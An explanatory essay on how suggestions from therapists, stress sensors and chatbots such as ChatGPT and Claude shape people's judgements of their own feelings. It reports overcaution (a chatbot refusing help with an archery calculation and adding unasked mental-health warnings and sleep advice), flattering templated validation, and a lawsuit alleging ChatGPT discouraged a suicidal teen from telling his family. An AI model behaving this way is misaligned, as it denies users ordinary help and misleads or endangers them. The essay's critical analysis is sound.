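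In Anderson and colleagues' survey, 94% agreed that people can repress traumatic memories for years and then recover them. This belief makes a recovered memory seem plausible, and an unhappy client who holds it can take her unhappiness as evidence of repressed trauma. Among respondents who had recovered memories outside therapy, 16 of 51 said they took the memories more seriously because of feelings such as insecurity or depression. Abuse may have caused these feelings, but they are also common in people who were never abused.

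Authority probably matters, though there is less direct evidence for it. Loftus and Mazzoni (1998), in *Using imagination and personalized suggestion to change people*, attribute the strength of the dream method to the clinician's expertise and to tailoring the interpretation to the individual. The dream experiments produced larger changes than most studies in which people only imagined an event. But to isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to compare a clinician and a layperson giving the same interpretation. The bone-density result suggests that a good reason can persuade people almost as well as a personal consultation.

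The experiments give little support to the idea that repetition strengthens false beliefs. In three studies, students imagined childhood events up to five times, and none found a significant effect on belief. But imagining something five times in a laboratory is different from hearing it from one's therapist for months. Brewin and Andrews' critics argue that experiments throughout the field are weak versions of what happens in therapy. *False Memories and Free Speech*, the pair's reply, disputes this. A therapist can't usually produce a parent who swears that the event happened, as the researchers in the mall experiment seemed to.

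An Italian case best illustrates repeated suggestion. A teenage girl entered therapy with no memory of abuse by her father. *A court ruled case on therapy‐induced false memories* draws on records of the sessions, in which the therapist repeatedly suggested that he had abused her. She was reluctant at first but gradually accepted it. A court convicted the therapist of causing her psychological damage, but an appeal court later overturned the conviction. It is clear from the records that she gave way, but not how far she believed what she said. The same is true of the young woman in cognitive therapy who ended up answering "that's the way it is".

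Finally, people seldom check whether their recovered memories are accurate. Of the 51 people in Anderson and colleagues' survey who had recovered memories outside therapy, 48 had never directly asked anyone to confirm that the abuse happened. They may have had good reasons, since the person best placed to know was often the suspected abuser, and asking a relative could split the family. But without checking, doubts are hard to resolve. One participant, who had thought about the memories every day for years, wrote, "I have no idea if they were real or not."

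In another case from the survey, a participant described memories of abuse returning after their mother commented that they had hated men. "And it flooded," the participant wrote. The mother may have noticed a real sign of abuse without understanding it. Her remark could also have suggested a feeling that the participant then attributed to abuse.

### Childhood events and present feelings

The psychoanalyst Phil Mollon (2002), in *A response to Dr. Elizabeth Loftus´ presentation on false memories*, accepts that suggestion can occur in any therapy and that clinicians should try to minimise it. He adds that analysts are mostly concerned with a patient's assumptions about herself and the people close to her. When they reconstruct her early development, they are usually describing events in her mind. An analyst who keeps to these subjects is less likely to cause a false accusation, but his interpretations,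 such as that a client is angry, are much harder to check than a claim of childhood abuse, which hospital records or a sister's memory might confirm or refute.

This makes it harder to apply the experiments to emotional interpretation, and it isn't obvious whether clients would be easier or harder to persuade than the students. A client told that she is angry can ask herself how she feels, whereas the students in the dream experiments were judging a time they couldn't remember. She may be harder to persuade about a strong, simple feeling in the present, and easier to persuade about a faint or mixed one, or about the cause of a feeling.

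Her advantage disappears if the therapist can explain away what she finds. The clinician in the dream script did this by saying that people bury unpleasant memories, so a student's failure to remember no longer counted against the interpretation. A therapist does the same with a feeling by saying that relief can be a way of not feeling anger. If the client accepts this explanation, she can't use her own experience to correct him.

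A suggested feeling can also become real, whereas a student who was never lost at the age of two can't make it true by believing it. A therapist may tell a client "You're furious with her" when the client isn't, and the client may become furious by the evening. If the client then reports her anger, she is neither lying nor misremembering.

Her memory of the funeral may change as well. Patihis and Pendergrast warn that when therapists encourage clients to see real childhood events in a worse light, clients may misremember how angry or distressed they were at the time. They cite research by Linda Levine, who asked supporters of the American presidential candidate Ross Perot how they had felt when he dropped out of the 1992 race, and compared their answers with what they had said at the time. Their memories had shifted towards their current view of him, even though no therapist had suggested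 anything to them. In Anderson and colleagues' survey, 273 people said that they had always remembered certain events but only later understood them as abuse, almost five times as many as had recovered memories of abuse they had known nothing about. Many of them had probably learned something true about their childhood, but even a correct new understanding could distort their memory of what they had felt then.

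So the client in the funeral example might say a month later that she had been angry all along, and believe it. If she had written to a friend from the reception about how peaceful the day was without her sister, that message would be better evidence of what she felt than her memory.

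## A stress sensor that told people how they felt

People judging how they feel right now can consult their own experience, unlike the students in the dream experiments. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky, Wu and Whittaker (2018) tested whether a sensor could still sway people's judgement of their feelings.

The sensor measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. People sweat a little more when they are aroused, whether from fear, excitement or hard concentration, so a rise in conductance is decent evidence of arousal but poor evidence of what a person feels. Even machine-learning models that combine several bodily signals often predict people's reported feelings no better than guessing the average.

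The team first surveyed 188 people about devices that track their users automatically, as Hollis (2018) describes in her doctoral dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*. Respondents chose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and gave their main reason for wanting each. Of those who wanted to track their use of time, 79.4% hoped to reach a goal or improve. Those interested in mood more often wanted to understand themselves or see how their moods related to other parts of their lives (63.3%). For stress, the figure was 42.4%. Many respondents expected such devices to measure their emotions objectively. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions." People who want a device because they doubt their own sense of what they feel have a reason to believe its reading over their own.

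In the experiment, 64 participants worked on reasoning puzzles while the sensor tracked their skin conductance and vibrated when it rose. The researchers told some participants that the system detected when they were "alert and engaged" and told others that it detected when they were "stressed". A control group received no interpretation. Afterwards, the researchers compared how the participants judged their own emotions and asked them about the experience.

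The label significantly influenced what people said they had felt, although the underlying signal was the same. Participants described testing the system but still went along with it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. One person thought such a system "could tell me about an emotion I don't know that I am feeling".

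Hollis and colleagues call this deference, but it goes further than what Jack and Helena did. They deferred to their therapists while privately keeping their own view, whereas a participant who overrides her own judgement because she thinks a device is more accurate has probably adopted its label. Her trust isn't foolish, because the sensor does detect something she can't easily feel, just as a thermometer can correctly show a fever in someone who says she has none. Her mistake is to assume that a device that can measure sweat can also identify an emotion.

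The size of the effect is uncertain because the study split only 64 people into three groups of about 21. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is large. Studies this small tend to overestimate the size of any significant difference they find.

### A meter that moved at random

Two members of the team had already worked on a system with no accuracy. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As people typed, a gauge on the web page moved at random after each longer word, with a slight bias that made it drift upwards for some people and downwards for others. The researchers told them in a note that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing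 was. Because the gauge didn't react to short words such as "is" and "the", it seemed to respond only to informative words.

The 12 participants gave the meter a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many had tested it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and inferred that the algorithm associated both words with good things. Another took the blame for a poor match: "I did not give it enough to work with." Three participants wrote as if the meter could detect their real mood behind the text. One of them had gone through a hard week but had written mostly about minor problems and some pleasant events. When the gauge gave a much gloomier reading than the writing seemed to deserve, the participant thought of the hard week.

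Springer and colleagues describe the study as a small pilot and changed the system between the first four participants. The meter could also be right by luck. If someone wrote three gloomy paragraphs, it had about an even chance of drifting downwards, and she couldn't have known from one session that this was a coincidence. So the pilot is better evidence that people struggle to detect a useless meter in one sitting than that they would trust one whose readings kept conflicting with their feelings.

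Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues had earlier studied a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct the program's description of them but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one said. Rennie's clients kept quiet partly to protect their counsellors' feelings. People don't need to protect a program this way, so the users' reluctance probably came more from its apparent authority.

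### Evidence since the sensor experiment

These experiments came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Neither a gauge nor a vibrating watch can respond to an objection or explain its reading. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the comparison between "stressed" and "alert and engaged".

The closest follow-up is in Hollis's dissertation, where 139 students took a maths test with a handheld skin-conductance sensor and a watch that vibrated when conductance rose. She told all of them that the vibrations indicated stress, but varied what she said about the system's purpose. One group read that it would help them reduce stress, and a second read the same with instructions for slow breathing. A third read that it would help them understand themselves and that feeling stressed was fine. The fourth read nothing about its purpose.

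Anxiety rose by an average of 5.4 points during the test, on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between the groups. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because all four groups heard the same label. The result also can't show whether the label made anyone more anxious, since every group had both the vibrations and the test. Hollis suggests that people readily accept a system's account of how they feel but decide for themselves what to do about it. Some also resented the feedback, including one student who "hated the buzz" and found it patronising, like a reminder that the test was going badly.

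Explaining how a system works may not prevent misplaced trust. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) explained to people how a working emotion detector operated. The explanation made some people think the detector was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from their posts. Some thought the software must be accurate because they believed technologies such as AI are inherently accurate. Others doubted that anyone could observe inner emotions from outside. The paper also mentions students who volunteered doubts about an emotion-recognition system at their school. People may be growing more sceptical as they learn about such systems, but scepticism in an interview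 may not protect them in practice, since the participants in the sensor experiment tested the system and their judgements still shifted.

### How a label might change a feeling

Arousal is often ambiguous, and a label may determine how a person interprets it. In the early 1960s, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and an explanation for it. On this view, a student with a racing heart could feel anxious or eager, depending on what she thinks caused it.

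Stuart Valins showed in 1966 that people's feelings may change even when they only believe their heart is racing. He had male students look at slides of semi-nude women while they listened to a recording that they believed was their own heartbeat. The recording changed speed for half of the slides. The students rated these slides as more attractive than the others and tended to choose them when offered photographs to keep. Men who heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats showed no similar preference. In 2007, Marcus Gray and colleagues reported that false feedback of a faster heartbeat made neutral faces seem more emotionally intense.

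False feedback has had less reliable effects on strong feelings. In 1967, Valins and Alice Ray led people who were afraid of snakes to believe that their hearts stayed steady when they saw one. These people later approached a live snake more closely than a comparison group did. Two other teams failed to replicate this result in the early 1970s. A false heartbeat may be able to shift a mild preference but not calm a strong fear.

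People may also interpret unexplained arousal as a bad feeling more easily than as a good one. In two experiments published in 1979, by Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo and by Christina Maslach, people with arousal they couldn't explain tended to feel bad, even in cheerful company. If that is generally true, people would more readily believe a device that told them they were stressed than one that told them they were engaged. A therapist who overestimates negative feelings, as most did in the study by Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, would be making the kind of mistake that clients are most likely to accept.

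A label can also direct attention. Someone who solved the last puzzle quickly but with a tight jaw may notice her jaw if she is told she is stressed, or her speed if she is told she is engaged. Valins suspected that his students had looked for something in the slides that would explain their heartbeats, and found it. John Barefoot and Ronald Straub tested this in 1971 by varying how long students could look at each picture after the false feedback. The feedback affected the ratings only when students had time to look.

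This would help explain why people who tested the random meter still trusted it. A person who checks whether she is stressed by looking for signs of stress will usually find some, just as the person who typed "father" found a rule in a random movement. She would learn more by also looking for signs that she was calm or enjoying herself. But Barefoot and Straub studied opinions of photographs, and examining your own feelings may work differently.

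The third explanation is that putting a word to a vague state makes it definite. The evidence on naming feelings is mixed. In 2007, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that people had less activity in the amygdala, a brain region that helps to detect threats, when they chose a word for the emotion on a face than when they matched a name to the face's gender. Many therapists encourage clients to name their feelings in the hope that it will calm them.

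In 2021, Erik Nook, Ajay Satpute and Kevin Ochsner tested how naming an emotion affects people's attempts to change it. In their first experiment, 80 participants looked at unpleasant pictures. Some only looked, some named the emotion they felt, some tried to think about the picture in a less upsetting way, and some named the emotion before trying to rethink the picture. Naming the emotion first made rethinking less effective, judging by how bad participants said they felt. A second experiment, with 60 participants, found that naming also hindered mindful acceptance, in which people let a feeling come and go without fighting it. The researchers suggested that naming an emotion may crystallise it, making it harder to see the situation differently.

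Both results can be right. Naming a feeling may calm people a little when they do nothing else, but get in the way when they are about to rethink what upset them. In the 2021 experiments, though, people named their own feelings, and nobody gave them a wrong word. If naming a feeling does make it harder to change, the client in the funeral example might struggle to return to her relief after agreeing aloud that she was furious, but no experiment has tested this directly.

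### Changed reports and changed feelings

A person's report can change while her feeling stays the same. A participant who hears that a device detects stress may write "stressed" when she would otherwise have written "focused". She may also give the answer she thinks the researchers expect. The sensor experiment relied on people's judgements of their own emotions, so it can't easily rule out either possibility. Some participants said they had trusted the system over themselves, which makes it less likely that they were just being polite, but they could have changed their opinion of what they felt without feeling anything different.

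Bodily changes are harder to fake out of politeness. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald presented a fast heartbeat through vibration, sound or both to people who were calm or under stress, and found that it could increase their heart rate as well as their anxiety. A slower or gentler rhythm might do the reverse. Dolan (2017), in *A heartbeat-like vibration can reduce the anxiety associated with public speaking*, reports that a wristband's pulse made people calmer as they prepared a speech.

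But a fast beat could excite people directly, as fast music does, without changing what they believe about themselves. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers need to do as Valins did and compare people who think the heartbeat is their own with people who know it isn't.

Research on exam nerves comes closer to isolating the effect of words. Hollis describes experiments by Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues in which students read either a favourable or an unfavourable account of arousal before a difficult maths test. The two groups then differed in measured bodily arousal. This suggests that an interpretation can affect people's bodies as well as the words they choose for their feelings. However, the students read about arousal in general and weren't told what they themselves were feeling.

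Valins's students also acted on their new preferences by keeping the photographs they had come to like. They still preferred these pictures when he asked them again some weeks later. He later found that the preference could survive even after he explained that the heartbeats were fake. By then the students may have found their own reasons for liking the pictures. If labels for feelings work in the same way, a correction from the therapist or the manufacturer may come too late to undo the effect.

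People's reported feelings and physical responses don't always change together. Katharina Kircanski, Lieberman and Michelle Craske studied 88 people who were afraid of spiders. Some of them described their fear in words while they were near a live tarantula. A week later, their skin conductance rose less near a spider than it did in people who had used other methods, but they didn't report being less afraid. Someone who relied on only one of these measures would conclude either that they had become calmer or that nothing had changed.

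There is good evidence that a label can change what people report, and some evidence that interpretations can change choices and bodily responses. There is much weaker evidence that a wrong label from a device can cause an emotion the wearer wouldn't otherwise have had.

### When a label is wrong

If labels partly shape feelings, a wrong label can later come true, as it did for the client in the funeral example. Her therapist was still wrong, because he was describing what she felt when he spoke. Her later anger shows that his remark affected her, but it isn't evidence that the remark was accurate.

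The case is harder when a person's feeling wasn't definite to begin with. A student halfway through a puzzle, with damp fingers and a quick pulse, may be neither stressed nor engaged until somebody asks her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions in roughly this way, by using concepts they have learned to make sense of bodily sensations. On Barrett's account, either label might become true of the student once she accepts it. "Grieving" would still be a worse label, because it fits neither her sensations nor her situation.

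A label can be unsupported even when it isn't plainly false. Hollis and colleagues could label the same signal "stressed" or "alert and engaged" because the signal didn't distinguish between them. If the system called a student stressed and she was, it was right by chance. The researchers suggest that designers might use such framing to help people, presumably by describing arousal in a more encouraging way. That might well make an exam more bearable, but it would work by suggestion, and the wearer would probably think she was getting a measurement.

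### From outsiders' disagreement to the person's authority

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that better sensors can't settle what a person feels, because of how people label emotions for computers to learn from. Developers usually ask several people, called annotators, to label each text, face or recording, and the annotators often disagree. Inoshita defines the meaning of an emotion as the whole spread of labels that annotators from a given population would assign under fixed instructions.

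Some of the uncertainty about that spread comes from asking too few people and shrinks as more people answer, but the rest remains no matter how many answer. For example, if 60% of a population would call a message sad and 40% would call it relieved, adding annotators will make the results settle at 60 to 40, not become unanimous.

Small panels also make emotions look clearer than they are. Three annotators chosen at random from this population would all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the message would seem to have only one meaning. Researchers can measure ambiguity with entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the labels, where p is the share of annotators choosing each one. With two labels, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. The message's true entropy is 0.97, but panels of three would give an average of 0.66. Small panels underestimate entropy on average because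 of Jensen's inequality, a mathematical rule that Inoshita also uses.

An AI system trained on such labels can therefore report "sad" with great confidence even when the message is ambiguous, a mismatch Inoshita calls the epistemic gap. Inoshita adds the premises that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover, even in principle, and that the person having the emotion has better access to the context that gives it meaning. Inoshita concludes that the final say should be "procedurally reserved" for that person.

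The warning about confidence is sound, and it applies to people too. A therapist doesn't learn more about his client by being certain that she is furious. But the argument that people are the authority on their own feelings has several weak points.

First, it may be possible to measure ambiguity that nobody can remove. With thousands of annotators, a developer could learn that the split was close to 60 to 40, and a system could report that split. The system would then have recovered the meaning as Inoshita defines it. The paper's practical point that developers rarely have enough annotators for each text is convincing, but it doesn't show that a system could never recover this meaning.

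The definition also concerns what outsiders would say the person feels, and they may disagree about a feeling that is obvious to her or all agree on the wrong one. If a hundred strangers heard that a woman's sister had missed their father's funeral, most would probably guess that she was angry or hurt. Inoshita accepts that a system may have limited authority where the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Under that rule, the client who was relieved would have the least protection when everyone made the same wrong assumption about her.

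Showing that a machine has no authority on people's feelings doesn't show that anyone else has it. If ten strangers disagree about a man's blood group after seeing his photograph, it doesn't follow that he knows what it is. The argument also needs the premise about access to context. But if a person has better access to her own feelings, she has it whether or not outsiders disagree with one another, so the statistics about annotators add little.

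That premise is often true, but Hollis reviews some exceptions. In one study, women looking back over a month relied on the belief that menstruation had affected their moods, but their daily records showed no such relationship. In another, distracted people relied on gender stereotypes when they recalled how they had felt moments before. People are probably the best judges of what they feel now and how strongly. They have less of an advantage in judging past feelings, and perhaps the least in judging causes, since a therapist who has heard many of a client's stories may notice a cause the client has missed.

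The case for giving her the final say is stronger on ethical grounds, and an earlier proposal by Kim (2026), discussed in Inoshita's paper, defends it that way. A patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon knows more about it, because it is her body. Similarly, a woman has to live with the consequences if her employer's software records her as angry or her therapist spends a month on her supposed fury. She can have the right to reject the label even if she is sometimes wrong about her feelings. Her therapist can still tell her he thinks she is mistaken, as long as he doesn't treat his view as settled.

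Letting people reject a label does little for those who already believe it. Participants in the sensor experiment were free to disagree with the device, but some set aside their own judgement. Hollis and colleagues recommend designs that involve users more actively in working out what they feel. One simple version would have wearers describe their feelings before seeing the device's reading. They might still change their minds, but they could compare the reading with their own earlier answer.

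## ChatGPT and Claude responding to distress users had not expressed

When someone types to a chatbot, it has only their words, its developer's instructions and sometimes details saved from earlier chats to work from. In 2025 and 2026, some users of ChatGPT and Claude complained that the chatbots reassured or warned them about feelings and symptoms they had never mentioned.

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to its most-used ChatGPT model. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company acknowledged that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrases it was cutting back.

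### "You're not broken"

OpenAI illustrated the change with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's answer began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then gave ordinary explanations, such as the surplus of men in tech circles, long working hours and the endless choice on dating apps. Near the end, it listed some possibilities about the user, for example that they kept attracting emotionally unavailable people, and assured them that none of these meant they were unlovable.

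The user had said nothing about feeling broken or unlovable. People usually deny something only when someone has raised it or might believe it. The psychologist Peter Wason argued in 1965 that negative statements are most natural when they correct something a listener might expect. So "you're not broken" makes most sense as a reply to someone who fears they are, and the user may conclude that their question sounded desperate.

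The denial is therefore an emotional interpretation, though it names no feeling, and it is awkward to correct. The client in the funeral example could answer "You're furious with her" with "No, I was glad." A ChatGPT user told "you're not broken" agrees with the statement, so they can't just say no. They would have to type something like "I never thought I was", which sounds defensive.

GPT-5.2's guess could have been right. Someone who asks why they can't find love has probably had some disappointments, and some people who ask will feel that something is wrong with them. Others will be mildly frustrated, curious about the city or joking. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the question or how they felt, so the example shows that GPT-5.2 made an unsupported interpretation but doesn't prove that it misread the user's feelings.

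GPT-5.3 Instant's answer still responds to a worry the user hadn't expressed, although OpenAI praises it for going straight into its answer without the "you're not broken" line. Its first sentence says that many smart, attractive people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and usually not because there is something wrong with them. A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the conclusion includes "Not a personal failure." The new version is less blunt than the old one because its opening is about people in general.

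The answer also contains guesses about the user's character. ChatGPT begins one list with "Based on how you talk about relationships" and writes that the user tends to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. In the published question, the user mentions relationships only to say they want one. ChatGPT also mentions that the user is about to move to New York. It can store details from earlier chats, and both claims may have come from there, but OpenAI doesn't explain them.

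The list would have been a safe guess even without any stored details, because hardly anyone wants a relationship without respect. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving every student in a class the same vague personality description. On average, they rated how well it described them at about 4.3 out of 5. People seldom correct a flattering, general guess, so a developer who relies on complaints won't hear much about it.

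### Complaints and later models

People on Reddit complained that GPT-5.2 made them feel "infantilized" by assuming they were panicking when they only wanted information, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and one user said that telling people to calm down has never once worked. Hall writes in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

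These anecdotes show that some people disliked the replies enough to say so, but not how many, and people comforted by the same words had less reason to post about it. OpenAI changed a product in response to the complaints, but it did not publish how often GPT-5.2 had misjudged users' feelings or how much less often GPT-5.3 did.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) analyses nearly 9,000 replies by a later model, GPT-5.6, to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. A statistical analysis separated three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of it. Endorsing was almost unrelated to the other two, so a reply could be very soothing without agreeing that the user's boss was cruel. Replies endorsed the user's view mostly by agreeing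 with the user's interpretation of events and moral judgements, and less by using more emotional language.

That is a different problem from the one in the San Francisco reply, because the user supplies the interpretation and the chatbot confirms it. The study also can't show whether GPT-5.6 comforts people who aren't upset, since nearly everyone who writes a venting post is upset about something. A test for false alarms would need plain questions about train times, tax forms and dating, and no one seems to have published one for any recent model.

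### Claude's reminder in long conversations

*System Prompts*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, contains most of the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in its app. In the version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to look out for signs that someone is unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. Claude should then avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest talking to a professional. It should also stay alert for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops.

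A model may follow its first instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, so Anthropic can add a text called the long conversation reminder to the end of a user's message. Anthropic says only that the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions. Fitzgerald's opinion piece *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages from a version that some users saw. The passages repeat the instruction about mania and psychosis and include instructions to skip flattery and critically evaluate the user's ideas.

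Users could see the reminder because it appeared in the reasoning that Claude displayed before answering. Someone working on a long project might learn that Claude had been told to check for signs of psychosis, even if its answers never mentioned them. Fitzgerald writes that users felt judged and began to doubt their own thinking. One user complained that every long conversation turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

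Fitzgerald's article is one-sided and has no survey or count to support its claims of psychological harm. Much of his anger is about Claude becoming more critical of people's ideas, which isn't the same as treating them as ill. His proposal that Anthropic hide its safety mechanisms from users is also doubtful, because a hidden instruction could still lead Claude to suggest that a healthy person see a doctor, and the person would have even less idea why.

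But he has a point about the trigger. A long conversation is weak evidence of mania. So are excitement, working through the night and an ambitious theory, which are all common among graduate students in the month before a deadline. However, a delusion that a chatbot encourages may take hours of conversation to build up, and an instruction that has lost its effect by then won't protect the user. Anthropic also included the useful safeguard that reasonable disagreement with Claude shouldn't count as detachment from reality. If a user objected to being treated as ill, Claude could otherwise take the objection as evidence of illness, much as a therapist who sees a client's "no" as resistance takes it to confirm an interpretation.

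Anthropic changed its rules about inferring users' mental states during 2026. Its late May prompt, published in English on the Russian documentation page *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), includes a rule that Claude should avoid claims about anyone's mental state or motives, including the user's, because it can't verify what the user tells it. The wellbeing section of the April prompt didn't include this rule.

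Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) extended the rule. Claude shouldn't name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed, even conversationally. It also shouldn't explain someone's eating problems by a trauma or relationship they haven't mentioned, which Anthropic calls "speculation presented as insight". In the terms used for therapists, this rule forbids guessing at causes. Anthropic kept these rules in September in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but the wellbeing section of its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) leaves out the one about mental states.

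| Prompt (2026) | Watch for mania or psychosis | Avoid claims about the user's mental state | Long conversation reminder listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, May 28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fable 5, June 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, November 9 | Yes | No | Yes |

The prompts are for different models, so the last row doesn't show that Anthropic has abandoned the rule. Training may have made the rule unnecessary for Opus 5. The published text is also incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt no longer mentioned, and the model described rules for that feature from an unpublished part of its instructions.

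Two of the rules are hard to follow together. If Claude tells a user that it is worried about psychosis, it is making a claim about the user's mental state. It could instead mention only what the person has written, for instance that they haven't slept for three nights and believe their neighbours are sending them signals, and suggest seeing a doctor. A good reflection in therapy does something similar. But Anthropic also tells Opus 5 generally not to quote or paraphrase users' messages, because this can seem rude. Fewer paraphrases may make Claude less irritating, but they also give users fewer easy chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

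### Unasked advice to sleep

In a May Fortune article, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude advising them to rest, sometimes repeatedly. One message read, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Some users found this thoughtful and others found it annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One person said this often happened at about 8:30 in the morning.

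Although tiredness isn't an emotion, Claude made a similar mistake when it gave advice suited to a tired person at night to someone who might have just had breakfast. Anthropic's system prompt supplies the current date when a conversation starts, so Claude may have had no reliable way to tell that hours had passed and the user had slept. This mistake was easier to spot than a wrong claim about a hidden feeling, because the user could check a clock.

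Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. He didn't explain the cause, and the experts Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted could only guess at it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineer at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases common in its training text, which contains a lot about people needing sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, proposed that a hidden instruction caused the habit, or that Claude produces closing phrases such as "good night" when it is running out of room for the conversation.

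A hidden instruction about sleep is possible, since part of the prompt is unpublished. The published wellbeing rules for Opus 4.7 don't mention sleep, but they tell Claude to try, in ambiguous cases, to ensure that the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way". This broad instruction could lead Claude to give a lot of advice about bedtime, though nobody has shown that it did.

### Documented and conjectured causes

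The companies have documented some likely causes of these replies but haven't shown that they had this effect. One likely cause is safety work. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's measures, quotes the company's report that a model update had focused on mental health concerns such as psychosis and mania. A model trained to respond carefully to people in crisis might become too quick to treat users as if they were in crisis. GPT-5.2 Instant was overcautious on other subjects too. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, it began with a long explanation of what it couldn't do, in case the target was real. But OpenAI hasn't said that its mental health training produced "you're not broken".

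Companies also train chatbots on replies that people like. Anthropic says it rewards Claude in training for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm, and defines "appropriate" partly by people's feedback on how Claude should act. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made an older model too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings.

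Training on replies that raters liked may have led to replies that users hated. A rater who reads one gentle answer to a sad message may reasonably score it highly, but the same answer is much less welcome the tenth time, in reply to a question about archery or rent.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that chatbots comfort people according to a formula. It identifies ten tactics people use when responding with empathy, such as paraphrasing, giving advice and asking questions. Another is validation, for example "You're not overreacting", which has the same form as "you're not broken". In the first study, three language models and freelance writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters found the models' replies more empathic, scoring them about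 4.2 on average, against 3.7 for the writers' replies.

The researchers then turned each reply into a string of letters, with P for paraphrasing, V for validation, A for advice and so on, and searched for a pattern that fit as many strings as possible. The pattern they found starts with an optional expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrasing and validation follow in some order, then sometimes encouragement, then advice and information, with more validation mixed in later.

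| Replies that fitted the pattern | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| First study (303 model replies, 290 human) | 83–90% | 40% |
| Second study (2,962 model replies, 1,000 human) | 60–83% | 6% |

The people in the second study were Reddit users with highly rated comments, and they wrote far more about their own experiences. The pattern came from the first study's data, so the second study is a fairer test of it. The pattern is still loose, and the models' replies weren't interchangeable, since they referred to the details of each post.

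The models rarely asked questions; in the first study, the three models did so in 6%, 11% and 1% of replies. Asking "How do you feel about it?" is the simplest way to avoid a wrong guess, and Hill's small study of therapy sessions found that open questions led to as much insight as interpretations. A model that almost never asks has to guess what users feel or leave feelings out, and validation appeared in about 90% of replies or more.

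Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a template used in every situation is, almost by definition, somewhat insensitive to context. But all the posts in their studies came from people who wanted support, and the models were older than GPT-5.2. It is fairly natural to infer that the same habit carried over to replies to people who only wanted information, but the studies did not test this.

### The case for intervening

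Developers have strong reasons to make chatbots look for distress. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. Other families brought similar lawsuits later that year.

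The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If so, a more sensitive detector would have made little difference without a better response to what it detected.

Warmth can also be dangerous when a chatbot does recognise that someone is upset. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes replies that sound deeply supportive while following the logic of a distressed person's delusion. The study tested models in simulated conversations of many turns because harm can build up in ways that a single reply doesn't reveal. A chatbot that never questioned a user's state of mind would avoid offending healthy people that way, but it couldn't help someone whose beliefs were becoming dangerous.

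In Anthropic's published tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and to 86% of longer test conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. It refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on these topics. This refusal rate is the tests' closest measure of false alarms, but it doesn't count answers that reassure users about distress they hadn't expressed, such as by telling them that they aren't broken.

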